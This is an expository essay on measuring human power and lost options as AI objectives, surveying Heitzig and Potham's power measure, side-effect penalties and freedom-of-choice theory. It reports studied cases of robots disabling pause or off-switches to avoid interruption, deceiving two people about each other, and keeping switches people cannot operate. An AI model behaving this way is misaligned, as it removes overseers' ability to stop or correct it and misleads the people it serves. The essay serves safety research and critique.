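They consider a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. A working button adds to what Ana can do, but she may press it and lose the robot's help. She can restart the robot after a pause but not after destroying it, so for most parameter settings the robot leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button. In their numerical example, its help raises her power from 90 units to 100, and the robot leaves a pause button working as long as the chance that she pauses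 it at each step is below about 1 in 11. In the 2025 paper, a robot that expected her to pause it on 1% of steps and destroy it on 0.1% would leave both buttons working only if she kept at least 92 of her 100 units of power without its help.

The threshold for disabling the pause button depends on whether goals are counted or measured in bits. The earlier paper counts effective numbers of goals, so that each button adds one goal to a hundred. The 2026 proof describes the same quantities as bits but keeps the formula for counts. If the calculation is redone in bits, with the other exponents set to 1, a robot whose help less than doubles the number of goals Ana can attain always leaves the button working. If its help multiplies that number by a thousand, the robot disables the button unless she presses it less often than about once in a thousand steps. With either unit, a more useful robot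 has a stronger reason to prevent interruptions, so the problem is worse for the powerful systems that people would most need to be able to stop.

The 2025 paper applies the same reasoning to a pill that would put someone into a permanent coma. If she has about 100 effective goals and the robot looks far ahead, it will give her the pill only if the chance that she takes it is below roughly one in a million at each step.

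### False beliefs and surplus switches

Heitzig and Potham concede that their robot might deceive people about one another. In their example, two people each choose whether to yield or push ahead. If only one pushes ahead, she is certain to reach her goal and the other has a one in three chance. If both push ahead, each has a one in six chance, and if both yield, each has a three in four chance. Someone who expects the other to push ahead does best to yield, so a robot that can influence their beliefs convinces each that the other will push ahead. Both then yield, and the result is more equal and, by the robot's measure of power, better than anything they would have reached with accurate beliefs. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for differences between what people believe and what the robot predicts. The penalty would have to come from outside the measure of power, because the deception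 is an improvement by that measure.

The robot may also gain more power than it passes on. In another example from the 2025 paper, it opens a series of boxes of switches that control different parts of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches, and only the robot can read the rest. It hands over the switches people can read and keeps the others, because handing over the rest would take time and help nobody. Ana's power grows with every box, but the robot's grows faster. The robot would use its own switches if it needed them to reach the next box. Heitzig and Potham think it debatable whether this is a problem as long as human power is also rising. Accepting it means relying on the robot's objective and world model to stay correct, since by then nobody else could operate most of the switches.

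People might also come to depend on a robot that later breaks down. Heitzig and Potham propose that the robot plan as if it might stop working at any time, or even turn into an agent that minimizes human power. It would then have a reason to leave people able to manage without it.

### Why the robot should not maximize fully

None of these calculations is safe if the measure is slightly wrong, and Heitzig and Potham assume that it will be. Their world model will contain errors, and their definition will almost certainly miss some aspects of power. A robot that always took the highest-scoring action would tend to find the places where the score is too high. They therefore make each action's probability proportional to

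2^(β_r × Q)

where Q is the long-term human power, in bits, that the robot expects after the action, and β_r sets how strongly it favours better actions. If β_r is 5, an action that scores one bit higher is 32 times as likely.

The same softness means that the robot can still take terrible actions. Suppose one action would permanently leave Ana with 0 bits of power, and another would leave her with 2. With β_r at 5 and the other exponents at 1, the robot picks the first about once in a thousand choices, so if the opportunity keeps returning, it will eventually take it. The 2025 paper runs into this problem when some of the switches in the boxes can destroy the world. The robot takes into account that it might flip one by accident, so beyond a certain point it does best to stop opening boxes, but it may then open another box by accident. A higher β_r makes such accidents rarer but also makes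 the robot more able to exploit errors in the measure. The paper suggests that the robot could plan as if it were more likely to act by accident than it really is.

### What has been tried

The 2026 results are derivations about toy models with one person and a few states, and Heitzig and Potham describe the propositions in their main text as somewhat informal. They offer other predictions as hypotheses without formal analysis, for example that the robot would follow social norms and refuse to give people the means to harm others.

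The 2025 paper reports their one experiment. A simulated person stood behind a locked door on a small grid, and the robot could fetch a key. The robot did not know which square the person wanted to reach, and every open square counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to pick up the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. An assistant that only counted the squares within the person's reach would probably have learned the same thing, so the experiment does not test the features that set this measure apart, such as its treatment of mistakes and promises. The robot had also learned in advance how the person would behave for every possible goal.

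Heitzig and Potham have announced a companion paper on estimating the measure in larger settings and testing the approach, but it does not seem to have appeared by early October 2026. They also call for independent attempts to break the approach and name "wishful thinking" as one fault to look for. A robot that learns its own model of people could overestimate how well they cope, and it would then calculate that human power is high while the actual people could do very little.

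## Keeping options open instead of adding more

A robot that maximizes Ana's power nearly always has something to change in her house. Several AI researchers chose a more modest aim. They gave a robot an ordinary job, such as carrying a box across a room, and penalized it for the options it destroyed along the way. They were worried about side effects, meaning damage a machine does because nobody thought to forbid it. If the designer rewards the robot only for delivering the box, it has no reason to avoid a vase in its path.

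A penalty for reducing empowerment would miss some of this damage, because Ana's empowerment stays the same when a broom cupboard replaces the street. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about a robot that destroys one object and replaces it with another. Its penalty therefore compares possibilities one at a time, so that a new one never makes up for a lost one.

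### Three ways to charge for lost options

Their measure, *relative reachability*, starts from R(x; y), which expresses how well the robot could get from state x to state y if it did its best. R is 1 if the robot is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and slightly lower for each extra step. The penalty for an action is

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0), over all states y

Here s is the state after the action, s′ is the state that would have followed if the robot had done nothing at that step, and |S| is the number of states. The full version also runs both states forward with the robot idle, to catch delayed damage. The robot maximizes its task reward minus β × d, where β sets how heavily lost options are penalized. Choosing what to compare the robot's action with is a known difficulty for all these measures.

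Suppose a room contains two vases, each either intact or broken, which gives four states, and ignore the discount for extra steps. If the robot breaks one vase, it can never again reach the two states in which that vase is intact, so d is 2/4, or 0.5. If it breaks both, it loses three of the four states and d is 0.75. An older kind of penalty, which depends only on whether the robot can return to where it started, would be 1 in both cases. Krakovna and her co-authors objected that such a penalty is the same for a hundred broken vases as for one. Their own measure corrects this only partly. With many vases, d is 1 − 2^(−k) after the robot breaks k, so the first adds 0.5 and the tenth adds about 0.001, which gives a robot that has already broken nine almost no reason to spare the rest.

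*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, replaces the list of states with a set of stand-in goals. These can be random. For each goal i, Qᵢ is the total reward the robot could collect if it switched to that goal after its next action. The robot's adjusted reward is

R − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

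Suppose the robot is considering moving a heavy cabinet. Three stand-in goals would be worth 10, 6 and 4 if it did nothing, and 10, 3 and 7 if it moved the cabinet. The absolute changes add up to 6, which is 0.3 of the total of 20. With λ at 0.67, the value in most of Turner's experiments, the penalty is 0.2, so a task reward of 1 falls to 0.8.

The robot is also penalized for making the third goal easier. Turner and his co-authors penalized gains as well as losses because of the off-switch. A robot that expects someone to turn it off can raise its score on every stand-in goal by hiding, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a grid with an off-switch, comparing the robot's actions with a run in which it did nothing. The robot disabled the switch under the discounted versions that penalized only losses, and left it alone under those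 that penalized any change. However, penalizing any change also penalizes improvements.

In the *future-tasks* method, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, gave the same idea a clearer justification. Side effects matter because people may later want the robot to do something else in the same place. When the current task ends, the robot therefore receives a bonus for the tasks it could still do. In a world without chance events, the bonus is

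β × Σ F(i) × γ^max(nᵢ, n′ᵢ)

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, nᵢ is the number of steps the robot would need for it, and n′ᵢ is the number it would need if it had done nothing so far. The formula uses the larger of nᵢ and n′ᵢ, so the robot gains nothing by making a task easier than it would have been anyway.

As an example, suppose a robot in a restaurant could snatch a plate of sushi from a customer. In this example, γ = 0.9, β = 1 and there are three equally likely future tasks.

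| Future task | Steps if the robot does nothing | Steps if it takes the sushi | Credit for doing nothing | Credit for taking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelve a cup | 2 | 5 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Sweep the floor | 4 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Serve this sushi | impossible | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.49 | 0.42 |

The robot scores higher if it leaves the customer alone. Without the comparison, taking the sushi would score 0.74, because it preserves a task that the customer is about to make impossible. The difference of 0.07 is also the relative reachability penalty for these three goals. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same incentives in deterministic environments.

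### Results in small worlds

Researchers tested these penalties mainly on gridworlds, tiny simulated rooms made of squares. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. The robot can push it into a corner, where it gets stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it aside. Either way, the robot cannot restore the exact starting position, so a penalty for irreversibility gives it no reason to prefer the longer route. In the 2018 experiments, that penalty failed, while relative reachability and attainable utility both succeeded. But Krakovna's team chose β by trying eight values and keeping the one with the best average score on a hidden measure of what the designers wanted, so the tuning used some knowledge of the designers' wishes.

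The 2020 experiments avoided this by using the highest β that still let the agent finish its job. In a puzzle with two boxes and two coins, an agent with no penalty and one with a penalty for irreversibility each left both boxes stuck, while the exact future-tasks method left none stuck. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, but a neural network approximation averaged about one side effect per round, compared with three without a penalty.

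Turner's team found that attainable utility preservation could protect the box with only five random stand-in goals. They attribute this to correlation between goals, since breaking something useful tends to make many unrelated goals harder to achieve. The simplest version of their method still disabled the off-switch because it compared only the immediate effects of acting and waiting.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) offered a harder test, a game on a large grid where patterns of living cells grow and die. Its creators thought that neither relative reachability nor attainable utility preservation was ready for worlds like this. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation in this game with a single stand-in goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration. The agent earned points for building or clearing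 certain cells, while the researchers measured how much it disturbed green patterns that earned it nothing. The table compares this agent with one that had no penalty.

| Task | Disturbance of green cells | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build, few green cells | 28% of the ordinary agent's | higher |
| Build, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Clear red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Build while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

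Agents given a cruder penalty for any change to the grid disturbed fewer green cells in the second and third tasks, but they usually earned no reward in the fourth. All the agents were tested on the same levels they trained on. Using four or eight stand-in goals worked worse than using one, which surprised Turner and his colleagues because more goals had helped in the small gridworlds. The experiments show that a penalty based on stand-in goals can reduce damage in a complicated world, but the theory doesn't yet explain when it will.

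Later designs have used the idea as one component among several. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five objectives, including deferring to people, preserving access to the off-switch and a version of attainable utility preservation. Task reward has the lowest priority, so the agent cannot justify destroying options by doing its task very well. Other researchers sort the actions of language-model agents by how reversible they are. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's beliefs, which software can always roll back by deleting recent text, from changes to the outside world, which software can only partly roll back.

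Even sorting actions by reversibility takes judgement. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) drafted ratings for 536 software tools on a five-level scale and put 115 in the least reversible class. When Sufi reviewed a sample with help from an AI, 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft. Many disagreements were about who could carry out the repair, or whether someone outside might already have seen the change. Restoring an old copy of a file, for instance, can erase a colleague's later work.

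### Whose options these are

Every R and Q in these formulas describes what the robot could do, so these measures barely penalize holding a person captive, although they can penalize killing one. Suppose the robot bolts all four of Ana's doors and keeps the key. Her empowerment falls from 2 bits to zero. The robot can still unbolt any door, so without discounting it has lost no states and its relative reachability penalty is zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, each bolt adds at most 0.01 to the penalty. If the world model includes people, the penalty for killing her would be much larger, because the robot could never again reach a state in which she is alive.

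Heitzig and Potham criticize both kinds of penalty on these grounds. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes a less extreme case, in which a person can still end up in any of the same places, but the assistant's actions rather than her own now determine which one.

The original papers had a reason for measuring the robot's reach. Turner and his co-authors imagined designers who give a robot the wrong goal, notice the mistake and correct it. If the robot has kept its options open, it can still do what they wanted. The robot's options are also the designers' options as long as the designers control the robot. Ana's bolted doors are harmless if the robot opens them when she asks. The argument fails for an AI that people can no longer direct, which is the case a definition of catastrophe most needs to cover.

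Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, moved the measurement to other people. Their robot considers a range of value functions V, each describing how well someone else could do from a given state. One version adds to the robot's reward the average of

min(V(s), V(s₀))

where s₀ is the starting state and s is the state in which the robot finishes. If one neighbour's prospects fall from 10 to 7 and another's rise from 10 to 15, the average goes from 10 to 8.5, because the second neighbour's gain doesn't count. This is much closer to protecting people. But someone has to supply the value functions, and a list of what other people might be trying to achieve is exactly what the random stand-in goals had avoided.

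Turner later turned the robot's perspective into a formal definition of power. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), the power of an agent in state s is

((1 − γ)/γ) × average over reward functions of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward a perfect player could collect from s onward, and the definition subtracts the reward for s itself because the agent receives it whatever it does next. If the agent looks far ahead and can settle permanently in any one of k places, each with a random reward between 0 and 1, its power is k/(k + 1), so two places give 2/3 and three give 3/4. The paper proves that, in many environments, the best policy for most goals keeps such options open. This result applies to perfect players and does not show that trained AI systems will seek power. Even for perfect players, the tendency has exceptions. In one of the paper's examples, the move towards a power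 of 3/4 is less likely to be optimal than the move towards 2/3.

This definition can also describe a person's power. Four rooms would give Ana a power of 0.8, and losing one would reduce it to 0.75. But the definition assumes that she never makes a mistake, whereas goal-attainment power accounts for her mistakes.

### What it is worth to wait

Economists have also studied lost options. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, asked how a planner should treat irreversible decisions, such as clearing a forest or flooding a valley. They showed that a planner who replaces an uncertain benefit with its average will choose the irreversible option too often.

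Suppose clearing a forest today yields 12. If the owner waits, she will learn whether the standing forest is worth 0 or 30, which are equally likely, and clearing it will then yield 10. If she has to decide today, her best choice is to keep the forest for good, which is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 30 = 15 on average. If she can wait, she will keep the forest if it is worth 30 and clear it if it is worth 0, which gives an average of ½ × 30 + ½ × 10 = 20, so being able to decide later is worth 20 − 15 = 5.

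If the yield from clearing today rises to 18, a planner who looks only at averages compares 18 with 15 and clears the forest, although waiting is still worth 20. Arrow, Fisher and Henry identified this mistake.

The calculation requires payoffs. If the standing forest might be worth 14 or 16 instead of 0 or 30, the average is still 15, but the owner would never clear it for 10, so learning its worth wouldn't change her decision and the option is worth nothing. In both versions a standing forest leaves her two possible futures and a cleared one leaves her one. Counting options therefore gives 1 bit in both, while the economic value is 5 in the original version and 0 in this one. The economic value also depends on her learning what the forest is worth. If she never will, waiting is no better than deciding now to keep it.

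Option value therefore gives value-light definitions some support, because a planner who doesn't yet know what is good has a reason to avoid irreversible acts. But when keeping every option is impossible or impractical, the planner also needs at least a rough idea of what people might come to want in order to choose which options to keep. Krakovna and colleagues suggest including such knowledge in their measures by weighting some states more heavily than others, or by learning from people which future tasks are likely.

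### Catastrophe as lost potential

The most widely used definition of an existential catastrophe is also based on options. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines it more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. His definition includes extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and a dystopia they can never leave.

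Under this definition, a catastrophe is existential only if the loss is permanent. A war that killed half of humanity would be a catastrophe in the ordinary sense, but not an existential one if the survivors eventually rebuilt. A comfortable world might be an existential catastrophe if nobody could ever remove its ruler.

Bostrom's definition depends on values because it includes the word "desirable". Without that word, a future in which people could choose freely among a trillion arrangements of coloured lights, but nothing else, would count as preserving a great deal of potential. Neither philosopher has to say which future is best, but both must distinguish futures worth having from the rest. The problem of the bolted doors also arises at this larger scale. If an AI has taken control of the world and could hand it back, but nobody can make it do so, every good future is still physically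 possible. Whether humanity has lost its potential then depends on whether "potential" means what could happen or what people could bring about.

### A floor at today's level

A definition based on what people can bring about could use a simple floor rule: the total power of humanity may never fall below its level today. Written with P for that total, s₀ for the present state and sₜ for the state at any later time t, the rule is

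P(sₜ) ≥ P(s₀)

This rule may be impossible for any AI to obey. People age and fall ill, storms destroy towns, and mines run out, so the total could fall even if the AI did nothing wrong. Turner and colleagues similarly reject a rule that an agent must always be able to return to its starting state, because irreversible events often make that impossible.

An AI that tried to obey the floor anyway might have to interfere with anything that could push the total below it, including what people do to themselves and one another. It might have to stop a mountaineer from risking her life, for example, because her death would lower the total. Limiting the rule to losses the AI itself causes would remove this incentive, but would also permit the AI to stand by during any disaster it had not started.

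The floor also applies to a total, which can hide one person's loss behind other people's gains. Heitzig and Potham's formula for that total, with its parameter for inequality set to 1, is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−I)

where I is each person's power in bits. Between two people with equal power, the formula works well, because if one loses a whole bit, no gain to the other can restore the total. In a large population the protection almost disappears. If eight billion people have 20 bits each and one of them falls to zero, the total recovers as soon as everyone else gains about 0.0002 bits. A rule that protects each person would need a separate floor for each, and eight billion floors are harder to satisfy than one.

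Finally, a floor blocks some irreversible acts that people want. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot that must always be able to return to its starting state, so it can never break an egg to make an omelette. The floor on human power is less strict, since losing an egg hardly affects that power and the meal may make up for it. But if the AI's model gave too little weight to the people a future outbreak might kill, the floor could forbid destroying the last laboratory stocks of smallpox virus, because that would permanently remove some options for research.

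Krakovna's team preferred a penalty to a fixed limit for this reason, because a large enough benefit can outweigh a penalty. The same flexibility makes a penalty unsuitable as the only protection against catastrophe. Relative reachability never exceeds 1, so with β at 100 the penalty never exceeds 100, and a robot would give up every option it had for a task reward of 101. A fixed limit with an exception for acts that people have agreed to would allow the omelette without letting a large enough reward justify other losses of options. The AI would then have to find out what people had agreed to, and for the smallpox virus, someone would have to decide whose agreement is enough.

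## Value choices hidden in the parameters

Before a robot can calculate Ana's power, its designers have to decide how finely to describe her house, which goals to count, how far ahead to look, how much to discount unreliable options and how skilled to assume she is. None of these settings describes what she wants, but each can reverse the robot's judgement about which of two situations gives her more power.

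### What counts as a different outcome

Suppose the robot bolts Ana's front door and installs lamps that can turn her walls any of sixteen colours. In a second flat, the walls stay white but the front door opens, so she can stay in or go out.

| What the world model records | Sixteen colours, door bolted | White walls, door opens |
|---|---|---|
| Location and wall colour | 4 bits | 1 bit |
| Location only | 0 bits | 1 bit |

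A robot that maximizes Ana's power will choose the locked flat for her if its model includes colours and the open one if the model includes only her location, even though the calculation is correct in both cases.

The coloured flat example depends on a model that describes the walls in detail but treats the whole world outside as a single place. With equal detail on both sides of the door, going out would lead to far more than sixteen outcomes. But adding detail does not always favour the open door. Suppose Ana has a keyboard with 64 keys and a memory that stores everything she types. Each key press adds 6 bits, while a step in one of eight directions adds at most 3, and less when different routes lead to the same corner. A model that records everything could therefore easily assign more empowerment to a locked room with a keyboard than to a city.

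Goal-attainment power counts goals instead of states, so the same problem affects the list of goals. Suppose the list contains the garden, the study, the street and eight separate goals for the kitchen, one for each chair Ana might sit on. Locking the kitchen leaves three goals (1.58 bits), while locking the other three doors leaves eight (3 bits), so the robot would shut her out of the garden, the study and the street instead of the kitchen. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge in an appendix that a list with many more variations of some goals than of others can distort the measure this way, by accident or through manipulation.

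They also mention very broad goals as a source of distortion. Ana attains the goal "Ana is indoors or outdoors" whatever happens. If the list includes a hundred such goals, she has log₂ 104 = 6.70 bits with four open rooms and log₂ 101 = 6.66 with one, so losing three rooms lowers her score by only 0.04 bits. With all four doors locked, she would still have 6.64 bits, well above a floor of 2.

One version in the appendix treats every state as a goal. If different routes can lead to the same state, the formula then effectively counts each possible continuation of events as a goal. Over three steps, without discounting or mistakes, the bolted hall with its seven light switches would again score higher than the hall with open doors, by 9.2 bits to 4.8. Heitzig and Potham's earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, advised against single-state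 goals because they behave badly when the world model becomes more detailed.

For the main version, Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list from what large language models have learned about human goals in general. The robot would then need no data about Ana's own goals, which they think would reduce the risk from modeling her goals wrongly. But the list would still come from a record of what people have wanted. It would probably also divide common wants more finely than rare ones, because people have written more about them.

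### Tomorrow or next year

Suppose the robot can either leave Ana's house as it is or start rebuilding it. If it leaves the house alone, she has four possible outcomes (2 bits of empowerment) both tomorrow and a year later. If it rebuilds, she is confined to the hall tomorrow (0 bits) but can choose from 64 rooms a year later (6 bits). A robot that looks one day ahead leaves the house alone, while one that considers only next year rebuilds it.

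If both dates count, the choice depends on the discount factor. When next year's bits have a weight of w compared with tomorrow's, the totals are 2 + 2w without rebuilding and 6w with it, so the robot rebuilds if w is more than one half. With a daily discount factor of 0.999, w is about 0.69 and the robot rebuilds. With a factor of 0.998, w is about 0.48 and it doesn't. It is hard to imagine an argument about Ana's freedom precise enough to choose between these two discount factors.

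Heitzig and Potham do not simply add up the bits. Their robot tries to keep this sum low:

Σ γᵣᵗ × 2^(−ηP), over all future times t

Here γᵣ is the robot's discount factor, P is people's total power at time t, and η sets how strongly the robot avoids periods when power is low. If η is 1 and both dates count equally, leaving the house alone scores ¼ + ¼ = 0.5 and rebuilding scores 1 + 1/64, or about 1.02. Lower scores are better, so the robot leaves the house alone, and discounting next year would not change that. It would rebuild only if η were below about 0.35.

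Their axioms would also allow a robot that is indifferent to uneven power over time, or even favours it. They chose a positive η to make the robot even out power over time. Many people would agree with them about the rebuilding, but somebody who accepts a year of hospital treatment to walk again makes the opposite choice. In a variant that first adds up power over each person's life, the weight on the future could depend on life expectancy. The robot might then judge the same rebuilding differently for a woman of thirty and a woman of ninety.

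### Reliable options and careful people

The exponent ζ in goal-attainment power makes unreliable options count for less. Suppose Ana could have two doors that always work or eight that each take her where she wants to go 60% of the time. With ζ at 2, the eight doors give her log₂(8 × 0.6²) = 1.53 bits, compared with 1 bit for the two reliable ones. With ζ at 3, the eight doors give her only 0.79 bits, so the two reliable ones rank higher.

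Heitzig and Potham chose 2 because it makes the scale symmetric, simplifies a related formula for channel capacity, and connects the measure to a known type of entropy. These mathematical reasons don't help anyone decide between a clinic that always cures two diseases and one that cures eight diseases 60% of the time. Most people would probably choose the second clinic, unless they already had one of the two diseases.

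The person's assumed skill has an even larger effect. Suppose Ana chooses from a menu of either 6 or 54 items, each item achieves a different goal, and ζ is 2. If β, which measures how carefully she chooses, is 2, the short menu gives her 1.1 bits and the long one −0.3. If β is 4, the short menu gives her 2.3 bits and the long one 3.8.

Skill is partly a matter of fact, and a later section discusses how an AI could learn it. But designers must still decide which skill to use: what Ana can do today, what she could do after some practice, or what an ideal user could do. If a robot assumed an ideal user, it would count a person with severe dementia as powerful because she has 54 buttons in front of her, but if it used her present skill, it would have a reason to take most of them away. Heitzig and Potham also let β vary with the situation, which gives the robot a reason to prefer situations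 where people choose more carefully. It could bring these about by teaching Ana to read the labels, or by hiding the wine, which she might welcome less.

### Why simple axioms lead to counting

Economists and philosophers faced these problems long before anyone proposed such measures for AI, when they tried to say how much freedom of choice a set of options gives. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, started from three axioms:

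- Any two sets with only one option offer equal freedom, because neither offers a choice.
- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets never changes which of them offers more freedom.

They proved that the only ranking that satisfies all three is the one that counts options. In the example of Ana's house, the kitchen alone offers as much freedom as the study alone, by the first axiom. Adding the garden to both keeps them equal, so kitchen and garden equal study and garden. The garden alone also equals the street alone, and adding the study to both keeps them equal, so study and garden equal study and street. Kitchen and garden therefore equal study and street, and the same reasoning applies to any two sets of equal size. The second axiom then ranks larger sets above smaller ones.

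Pattanaik and Xu described this counting rule as naive. Heitzig and Potham's requirements for individual power include close variants of all three axioms. If every goal is either certain or impossible, goal-attainment power is the logarithm of the number of attainable goals, so it ranks situations in the same order as the counting rule.

Amartya Sen rejected the first axiom. He compared being allowed only to hop home from the office on one leg with being allowed only to walk home normally. Each situation has one option, so the axiom treats them as offering equal freedom. Sen found this absurd because he would much rather walk. He concluded that we cannot judge how much effective freedom a person has without considering preferences. The same argument counts against the second axiom, since permission to hop adds little to the freedom of someone who can already walk.

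Sen emphasized the person's own preferences. Other economists use a set of preferences, which comes closer to what a value-light definition needs. In *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, Puppe and Xu call an option essential if removing it would reduce freedom. On one interpretation, an option is essential if it is the best available under at least one preference in the set. The option to hop then adds no freedom if nobody would choose it over walking. But someone has to decide which preferences belong in the set. Puppe and Xu mention that it could contain the preferences one person might have from different points of view, those of everyone in her society, or all those a reasonable person might have.

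Even an agreed set of preferences may not produce a usable ranking. Puppe and Xu's rule pools the options of two situations, finds the essential ones, and favours the situation that contains more of them. Suppose everyone would rather be in the garden than look at it through a window, and people differ about everything else. A situation that offers three windows then ranks above one that offers the kitchen and the study, by three essential options to two. The kitchen and the study rank above the garden, by two to one. But the garden ranks above the three windows, by one to zero, because no window is essential once the garden is available. A robot that always moved Ana to the freer situation would keep moving her through the same three situations. Puppe and Xu show that their rule avoids such inconsistencies only under very restrictive conditions.

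The political philosopher Ian Carter defends measuring freedom without judging the options. He argues that freedom has value beyond the value of the particular things a person is free to do, partly because people don't know in advance which options will matter. How much freedom someone has is then a factual question, separate from how good her options are. Carter can therefore say that a man who may only hop home is as free as one who may only walk, but worse off.

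This is a reasonable answer to Sen, but it doesn't help a robot whose only guide is the amount of freedom. A philosopher can measure freedom and then weigh it against other things. If the robot maximizes one number or keeps it above a floor, anything the number leaves out has no effect on its decisions.

Carter also needs a rule for what counts as one action, and he looks for it in physical extent, meaning the space, time and matter involved. In *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty* (1979), the philosopher Charles Taylor had already described a problem with this kind of counting. Communist Albania had abolished religion but had few traffic lights, so if freedom depends on the number of restricted acts, Albanians might count as freer than the British. A defender of counting can answer that a red light delays a driver by a minute, while a ban on religion removes a great many combinations of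 actions over a lifetime. That may well be right about Albania, but physical extent is generally a poor guide to importance, since repainting a room moves much more matter than signing a will.

### Stating the weights openly

Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, offer a way to count similar options for less. They were interested in questions such as what it means to value biodiversity. In their approach, the diversity of a set is the total value of all the attributes that at least one member has:

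D(S) = Σ λₐ, over every attribute a that some member of S has

Each λₐ is the value of one attribute, and an attribute that several members share counts only once. For Ana's two flats, the attributes could be "at home", "outside" and each wall colour. If "at home" and "outside" are each worth 1 and each colour is worth 0.01, the locked flat scores 1 + 16 × 0.01 = 1.16 and the open one scores 1 + 1 + 0.01 = 2.01. If every attribute is worth 1, the scores are 17 and 3, so the locked flat again ranks higher. The formula gives a sensible answer only if someone has first decided that colours matter little.

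In *Preference diversity*, Ammann and Puppe (2025) apply the same approach to groups of decision makers. They offer several models, which differ in the properties a person's preferences must have to add to the group's diversity. Anyone who uses the approach still has to choose between the models.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a related change to their own measure, in which the robot weights each goal by how likely the person is to have it. This would solve the kitchen chair problem. If Ana is equally likely to want each of the four rooms, each chair gets a weight of 1/32 and each of the other three rooms gets 1/4. Locking the kitchen then removes a quarter of the total and locking the other three doors removes three quarters, however many chairs the list includes. But to set these weights, the robot must form beliefs about what Ana wants, which Heitzig and Potham designed the original measure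 to avoid.

Some followers of the capability approach, which Sen founded, say explicitly which abilities matter. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including life, bodily health, play and control over one's environment. She holds that everyone is entitled to a minimum level of each, and that plenty of one does not make up for the lack of another. Her list includes free movement from place to place under bodily integrity, so in the example of the coloured flat, no number of wall colours can make up for the lack of free movement.

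Sen declined to endorse a fixed list because he thought public discussion should settle what belongs on it. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns proposed that people who need a list anyway should write it out, explain how they arrived at it, and start from an ideal version before cutting it down to what they can measure. In *Beneficent Intelligence* (2024), Alex John London and Hoda Heidari apply the approach to AI. They hold that a system benefits people when it helps them advance their life plans and respects their fundamental rights, and they count paternalism, deception and domination as failures to do so.

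Heitzig and Potham object that such a framework requires the AI to understand meaning deeply, and that the list of fundamental capabilities is hard to compile. The first objection has weakened because language models now handle words like "play" and "health" well in ordinary use. The second also applies to their own proposal, because someone or something must supply its list of goals. Nussbaum's list has the advantage that a citizen can read it and object to an entry, which would be hard with thousands of goals extracted from a language model.

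### How much the axioms reveal

Heitzig and Potham call the numbers that their axioms leave open "normative parameters", and they do not claim that their measure is free of values. The parameters are two discount factors, the weight on reliability, and three numbers for aversion to inequality between people, inequality over time, and uncertainty. They also explain the effect of raising or lowering each one.

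This is better than a measure whose judgements nobody has written down. A critic who dislikes the eight unreliable doors can argue for a ζ of 3, and everyone can work out what else would change. She can also dispute an axiom, such as the one requiring that the names of the goals make no difference, so that reaching a doctor counts for no more than reaching a particular chair. But the axioms allow any ζ above 1, including values on both sides of the reversal. Other axioms would also produce different measures. *Freedom of choice* (Klemisch-Ahlert, 1993) compares three classes of freedom rankings, including the counting rule, each singled out by its own set of axioms.

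A larger gap is that the six normative parameters omit the world model's level of detail and the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham treat both as inputs that someone else will provide, though they warn that both could lead to "convenient" but inaccurate models. Changing the level of detail raised the locked flat's score from 0 bits to 4 and made it the better home, while the six parameters stayed the same. An engineer could make that choice while deciding how much memory the model needs, without noticing that it was a judgement about Ana's freedom.

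One response is to act only on comparisons that do not depend on the choice of parameters. The economist James Foster proposed a similar rule for preferences, under which one set of options offers more freedom than another if every preference in a reference set favours it. A robot following this approach would not bolt all of Ana's doors without giving her something in return, because that lowers her power under nearly any plausible choice of parameters. But it could not decide about the rebuilding. It also could not rule out bolting her front door and giving her sixteen wall colours in return, unless someone had already decided that wall colours don't count.

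## Whether more options are better for people

However designers count options, they have to assume that having more of them makes people better off. Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* boldly defends that assumption. It starts from *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to gather the same means. Someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants to sail round the world would both benefit from money, health and allies. If this holds for nearly every long-term goal, an AI can help people reach their goals by making them more powerful, even if it doesn't know what those goals are.

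Cannell adds three premises about AI: that approximate measures of power will be useful drives for an advanced AI, that such an AI will learn a model of the world that includes itself and other agents, and that designers can turn a selfish AI into an altruistic one by changing whose power it maximizes. He compares the result to the golden rule, because the AI would do for a person what it would want done if it were that person and thought far ahead. One reader replied that the last premise doesn't follow from the others.

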